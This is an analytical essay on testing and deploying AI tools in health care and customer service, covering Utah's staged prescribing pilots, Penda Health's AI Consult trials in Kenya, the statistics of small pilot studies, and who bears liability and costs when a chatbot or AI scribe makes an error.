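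Finally, people review only a sample of the tool's outputs. A sample can track common errors but easily misses rare ones. If a tool makes five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used staged release for AI that prescribes medicine. The state's Office of AI Policy and an industry's regulator can agree to relax a rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage.

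In October 2026, a New York company called Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the one-year pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Patients answer questions about their medical history and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages:

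1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a doctor.

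To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

These conditions are specific, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. A count of disagreements also doesn't show how serious they are. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic graded each disagreement between its system and the supervising clinicians by the risk to the patient, which is more informative.

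### What no serious events in 100 patients can prove

"No serious adverse events" sounds like the strictest condition, but its strength depends on the number of patients. The arithmetic is the same as for a chatbot that gets through a run of simulated conversations without failing. The highest true rate *p* that would still produce a clean result in *n* patients 5% of the time comes from solving

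$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no serious errors occur in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none occur in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. An app that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of seriously harming no one in a test of 100 patients, and an 8% chance in a test of 500.

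Even those figures overstate the evidence for the app's safety, because two physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions. If no patient comes to harm in that stage, the result reflects the physicians' checks as well as the app's performance. Only about 400 of the first 500 patients receive a prescription that no doctor has approved, which raises the limit for the app alone to 0.75%. The first stage can still provide a good deal of information about the app if the physicians record every serious error they stop.

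Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without an incident. A small pilot has too few patients for that, which is a good reason to begin with acne creams, where a wrong prescription rarely does serious harm.

The same arithmetic supports a change that Utah made to the Doctronic pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. With ten equal groups, the old rule would have allowed the company to advance after 25 prescriptions in each. Finding no serious errors in 25 prescriptions is compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250. Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric medicines, requires a higher rate of agreement, over 98% for the first 250 requests and over 99% for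 the next 1,000.

Some doctors think even these stages allow too much. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, if the physicians were checking properly, but it doesn't cover the later stages. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, and it is the purpose of the pilots, since a doctor who reviews every prescription indefinitely has little more time for other patients. The disagreement is about how much evidence is needed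 before doctors stop reviewing every prescription.

Utah's thresholds have a gap in measuring benefit. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most outcome measures for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but deciding how much risk to accept also requires some idea of the benefit, which agreement with physicians doesn't provide. The relevant comparison is with what patients would otherwise have had, which might be a prompt renewal from their own doctor or several weeks without medicine.

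### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health's trials of AI Consult did include such a comparison. Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year in practice. AI Consult checks their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician makes every decision.

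Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the rest. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know the study involved an AI tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
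| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The results imply that the physicians saw treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so the comparison was with a high rate of human error. But two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

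The effect on patients was less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The median consultation also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### The changes that made clinicians use it

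Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically, and first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

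Penda also made red alerts less frequent after early versions of the tool flagged gaps in patient histories that were normal for a busy clinic. Another problem emerged only in real use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses arrived too late to help, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Even then, clinicians often ignored the tool. At first, those who had it left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda could make this comparison only because the tool was running silently for the control group. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Their rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The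 reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, though the intervals overlap and some of that growth could be chance.

A hospital that bought the same software and simply switched it on might therefore get much less from it.

### A later trial measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to test whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients there between April and July 2025. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family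 physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause about one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and the results make a benefit that large unlikely.

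The family physicians did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Better notes are a proxy for better health, but health outcomes did not measurably change. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement in two weeks. Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the physicians judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but the clinicians followed it fully in under 20% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool, so they measured its effect in ordinary conditions rather than its potential effect.

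An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to AI Consult. With 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the true rate of serious events caused by the tool could still be as high as about one in 1,600 (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three). Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

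### The cost of waiting

Testing in stages keeps a tool from people it might help, and the delay may sometimes lead to deaths. During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have AI Consult. The tool had been running silently and had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. An infant in the group with AI Consult also died, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues concluded that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the advice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

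The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Without AI renewals, some of them may not get a renewal at all.

A stated comparison answers this objection. If the definition of success includes what happens to people without the tool, a death that the tool could have prevented counts as much as one that it caused. The deployer can also estimate the effect of a delay. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, or 33,000 a month. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so a month without it would mean about 170 extra failures, if the trial's patients were typical. But the interval around that figure runs from about 430 extra failures to about 30 fewer. The deployer can't get this estimate from stories like Njeri's, because nobody hears about the visits in which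 the tool distracted a clinician from the right diagnosis.

It would be a mistake to demand proof about rare harms before any use, because a trial of 100,000 patients would take Penda months even if every visit qualified. Giving the tool to half of the clinicians helps some patients in the meantime if it works, and limits the damage if it doesn't. Where training staff takes months anyway, choosing at random who gets the tool first may add no delay.

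Another form of the objection is that people learn by using a tool, so caution slows learning. Penda did learn from use, since testing before deployment had not revealed that its software was slow. But it found this by sending observers to watch clinicians at work, and it needed the control group to discover that clinicians were ignoring the alerts. If Penda had released the tool to everyone at once, it would have had more users but no control group, and would have known less about what the tool was doing.

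The case for speed is strongest when mistakes are mild and the alternative is no care. Similarly, Utah's office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. When a deployer names the result that would lead it to stop a release, it can also name one that would lead it to give everyone the tool ahead of schedule.

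## Who pays when a trusted output is wrong

A tool that does well in a staged trial will still make mistakes afterwards. Each mistake can injure someone, create the work of checking outputs and correcting the bad ones, and lead to a legal bill if the injured person makes a claim. These burdens often fall on different people.

Suppose a doctor signs an AI scribe's note that contains an invented aspirin allergy, and a year later another hospital withholds aspirin during the patient's heart attack.

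| | Injury | Checking and correcting | Legal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | May lose customers if the error becomes known | Investigates the fault if somebody reports it | Small, if its contract caps what it owes the hospital |
| Hospital (the deployer) | Loses some of its patients' trust | Pays for audits and staff time | Usually pays if its doctor was negligent |
| Doctor who signs | Suffers distress and perhaps disciplinary proceedings | Reads every draft | Often pays nothing personally, but has to answer the claim |
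| Patient | Suffers heart damage or dies | May have to find the error and ask for a correction | Has to find a lawyer and prove the case |

The patient suffers nearly all the harm but had no say in choosing the scribe. A successful claim would bring the patient money, but only long after the heart attack.

### The work of checking

Generative AI can reduce the total time an organisation spends on a document while adding to the work of the person who checks it. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, write that the person who wrote an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that reviewers now do more than 80%. These figures are impressions from an industry panel discussion, not measurements.

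The percentages also don't show whether there is more work overall. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If a model now drafts it in half an hour and the reviewer needs four hours to correct it, the organisation saves five and a half hours, but the reviewer's work doubles. A manager who looks only at the total will consider this a success. Tate and Yang warn that overloaded reviewers sometimes let errors through. If these expert reviewers resign, the organisation may replace them with junior staff who trust AI text more readily.

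In hospitals, nurses do some of the work of checking AI output. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe Susan, a fictional nurse who is a composite of real nurses' experiences. During a 12-hour night shift, she deals with at least eight kinds of AI and spends part of her time looking for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders and suggesting corrections. Wells and Park find that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

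The AI Now Institute, which does advocacy as well as research, published this account in November 2026. *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's health research as "action-oriented". In 2024, a leader of the nurses' union National Nurses United made a similar complaint, saying that AI might worsen working conditions as nurses respond to false alarms and check recommendations for errors. Nurses are well placed to notice this extra work, but both organisations have reason to emphasise it. A composite character can't show how many hours the work takes, or whether the tools save more time elsewhere.

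### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident and may have had little control over it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to lower the nose, but the plane was soon at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning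 returned, which made it seem as if the correct action had caused the stall.

The official investigation found several causes, including the sensors, the feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. The British exemption of most AI scribes from the medical device rules similarly relies on a clinician's review, whether or not the clinician has time to do it well.

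Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

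The operators in these cases did make mistakes, so the idea is useful only if we compare the blame they received with the control they had. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians largely escaped blame because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the public learned of the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one.

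### Who is liable for a signed note

Doctors and nurses who sign AI-drafted notes are likely to face this kind of blame. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, an article on a nursing website, warns that American nurses remain legally responsible for verifying and co-signing AI-generated notes. Yesil Science's *AI scribes shift malpractice risk to doctors* (2026) calls clinicians "solely liable" because regulators hesitate to classify AI scribes as medical devices.

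That claim is too strong, and the post cites no law for it. The device rules determine what scrutiny a product gets before sale, not whom an injured patient may sue. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying an AI scribe without testing it. In England, state schemes normally pay negligence claims arising from NHS care, including GP care. A GP who signs a false note is therefore unlikely to pay the damages, but may still face a complaint and an investigation by the professional regulator.

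The doctor's liability depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Signing a note without reading it would be hard to defend. But a doctor might read the draft carefully and still miss a false allergy that looks plausible, as many careful colleagues would. Courts do not yet appear to have settled how thoroughly a doctor must check an AI draft.

The idea of a crumple zone only partly fits doctors who use AI scribes. The doctor was in the consultation and can change the draft, so she has more control than Elish's pilots had over their instruments. But the supplier chooses the model and the hospital sets appointment lengths. If a hospital books more patients because the scribe saves time, and then blames a doctor for reading too quickly, it is using the doctor as a crumple zone.

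Hospitals could make this less likely by saying exactly what they expect of the reviewer. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who should review an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

The hospital and the supplier divide the bill according to their contract. Dentons' *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* advises companies that buy a chatbot to agree with the provider on who is liable for its responses. Software suppliers' standard terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking outputs and cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. With that cap, a clinic that pays £5,000 a year for an AI scribe and loses a £200,000 claim could recover at most £5,000 from the supplier. A large hospital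 group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small practice probably can't. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but a patient who sues the supplier directly has usually had to prove that it was negligent.

### Why a deployer may skip a worthwhile check

The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A precaution is due if its cost is lower than the expected loss it prevents:

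$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a second check on a batch of notes costs 1 and removes a 1% chance of a loss of 500, which is an expected loss of 5. The check is worth making, because everyone together gains 4. But a deployer who would bear only a tenth of the loss spends 1 to save 0.5, and so has a financial reason to skip it. A deployer that bears a share *s* of the loss gains from the check only if

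$$B < s \times P \times L$$

In this example, *s* has to exceed one-fifth.

Negligence law can solve the problem only if injured people claim. A court that applied Hand's test would find that the deployer should have made the check, and would order it to pay the whole loss. But if one in ten injured people claims and wins full compensation, the deployer pays only a tenth of the total. People may not claim because they don't know that an AI tool was involved, can't prove that it caused the harm, or have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

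Lowering the cost of a check also helps. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's, reports that the New York hospital group now links every fact in an AI-generated summary to the original clinical note. If such links reduced the cost of a check from 1 to 0.4, even the deployer who bears a tenth of the loss would gain by checking.

The incentive can also produce too much checking. If doctors read drafts at home in the evening without extra pay, the check costs the hospital almost nothing. The hospital might then demand a review that takes up doctors' time worth twice the loss it prevents. A fair calculation has to include the time and injuries of everyone affected.

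### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on chatbot errors, Air Canada's bereavement fare case, concerned only a few hundred dollars. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that the chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, which the airline's policy didn't allow.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. The airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, in *Re*). The chatbot was part of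 the airline's website. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on that site, but the tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one page against another.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law, which already held people responsible for their pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, was more cautious, calling it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

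### German courts reach a similar result

A higher court has since rejected similar excuses in more detail. A German beauty clinic's website had a chatbot that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked whether the clinic's two managing directors, doctors known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, but neither doctor had completed specialist training. In later answers it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

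A consumer organisation sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, deals with several defences:

- The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the clinic's own conduct. The judges replied that the clinic chose to use it and could control what it said. After the complaint, the clinic had easily fixed the problem with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist.
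- The clinic said it could not have foreseen the error, because an outside company had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts. The judges didn't think foreseeability was necessary, but added that this error was foreseeable anyway. People considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about qualifications, and chatbots can invent answers. The clinic also had to answer for its contractor.
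- The clinic claimed that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges found no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

The second answer matters most for anticipating harm because it implies that a deployer should test the obvious questions before launch. The judges left open whether the result would differ if a user had prompted the false output with a leading question.

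The clinic must stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also owes the consumer organisation €260 for the cost of its warning letter. No patient received damages, because the case concerned misleading advertising, not an injury. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google, which had built its AI system itself. The court's interim injunction of 28 May 2026 concerned AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, which had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them. Google replied that its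 overviews reflect information already on the web, but *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the false connections appeared in none of the sources the summary cited.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot's statements even if it took reasonable care. The firm knew of no similar American ruling as of June 2026. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

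DLA Piper's prediction seems reasonable for false statements on a company's own website. The implications for scribes are less clear, because none of these rulings involved a physical injury or a professional who had approved the output.

Some customers get a remedy without going to court. In The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3*, a Toronto car dealer's chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for a used car, which was actually the amount she still owed on it. The dealer honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC called, but few people with a complaint about a chatbot can get a national broadcaster to help them.

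### The EU's new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 gives people in the European Union a stronger claim against developers because it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. This would still be difficult for a patient who has no access to the software, so the directive allows courts to order a developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, courts must presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

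If a doctor fails to catch the error, the developer still owes the patient the same amount. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that. Of the rules discussed here, this one does the most to stop a developer from shifting liability onto the doctor.

A developer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence should rarely apply to hallucinations, because developers have known about them for years.

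The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a hospital that only uses a scribe remains subject to national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

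It is also uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could compare its chatbot's medical advice to that tip. The comparison seems weaker for a scribe, because buyers pay for software that turns a consultation into an accurate note, and a scribe that invents an allergy has failed to do that.

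### What insurers exclude

Insurance can spread a large loss over many deployers, but some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest one, a general liability policy no longer covers injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted broader wording that excludes any use of AI from some professional and management liability policies.

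These exclusions apply only where an insurer adds them, and a claim about a doctor's care would normally fall under malpractice insurance instead. Yesil Science says malpractice insurers are "sounding the alarm" but names none, so a clinic would do better to ask its own insurer in writing whether its policy covers an error in an AI-drafted note.

If an insurer excludes harm caused by AI, the deployer has to pay for it, which should encourage more checking. But a small clinic may not have enough money to pay a large claim, which would leave the patient uncompensated. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a specialist policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurance like this could encourage deployers to audit their tools if insurers charged less to those who did, as they do for buildings with sprinklers.

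### Losses that nobody compensates

Even with good insurance and the new directive, several kinds of loss would usually remain with the people who suffer them.

| Loss | Why compensation is unlikely |
|---|---|
| A claimant waits months for an appeal after a faulty asylum summary | The claimant never sees the summary, and an appeal can correct the decision without paying for the delay |
| A pupil learns less maths | Nobody can show what that pupil would have scored without the chatbot |
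| A patient spends a week believing a false diagnosis | Distress usually has to amount to a recognised illness |
| A community gets a policy based on a synthetic survey | No individual can trace a loss to the survey |
| A nurse spends part of each shift correcting AI text | The law treats this as ordinary work |

The courts and the two families also bear most of the costs of the repeat sentencing hearing in Arizona. In many of these cases, each person loses too little to justify suing or can't prove the loss, so deployers have little financial reason to prevent such losses, even though the combined losses could be large.

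### Would stricter liability deter useful tools?

One possible remedy is to make deployers strictly liable, so that they pay for any injury their tools cause. They would then have a reason to run every check that costs less than the harm it prevents, and courts would not have to decide how much checking was reasonable.

Critics object that strict liability would discourage useful tools, and a simple example shows that it could. Suppose errors in doctors' own notes cause 8 units of harm a year, and the hospital has to pay for only 2 of them because the rest don't involve negligence. An AI scribe would reduce the total harm to 5 units. If the hospital were strictly liable for the scribe's errors, it would have to pay for all 5, so it might sensibly keep using doctors' own notes even though the scribe would make patients safer.

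The objection is right about this rule, but the problem arises because the law treats the two systems differently. If the hospital were strictly liable for both, its bill would fall from 8 to 5 when it adopted the scribe. Few countries would change medical law that much to accommodate scribes. A smaller change would be to leave hospitals under negligence law and hold developers strictly liable, as the EU directive does. Developers would presumably raise their prices, which might still deter some buyers, but the most error-prone products should become the most expensive.

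A second approach gives deployers specific duties, such as auditing a sample of notes every month. A hospital would know the cost in advance, so it would be less likely to avoid a tool for fear of one enormous claim. But it could audit the notes and ignore the results. A duty to withdraw the tool above a stated error rate would be harder to evade, as long as the regulator also specified how to count errors.

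Governments could also require deployers to carry insurance, as many do for drivers. Patients could then collect from the insurer even if the clinic went bankrupt. But insurers need records of past losses to set premiums, and they have few for generative AI. If they set premiums too high, compulsory insurance would keep small clinics from using tools that large hospitals could afford.

A compensation fund has a precedent in vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American companies to stop making them, which supports the critics' fear that liability can drive useful products off the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that pays for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault, funded by a small tax on each dose. A similar levy on scribes could pay injured patients quickly. But if every supplier paid the same levy, a careless one would have little reason to improve.

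None of these remedies helps people who don't know that an error affected them, such as an asylum claimant whose case was summarized incorrectly. Once an audit has found a serious error, telling the person affected would take little effort and might let a claimant challenge a decision before being deported.
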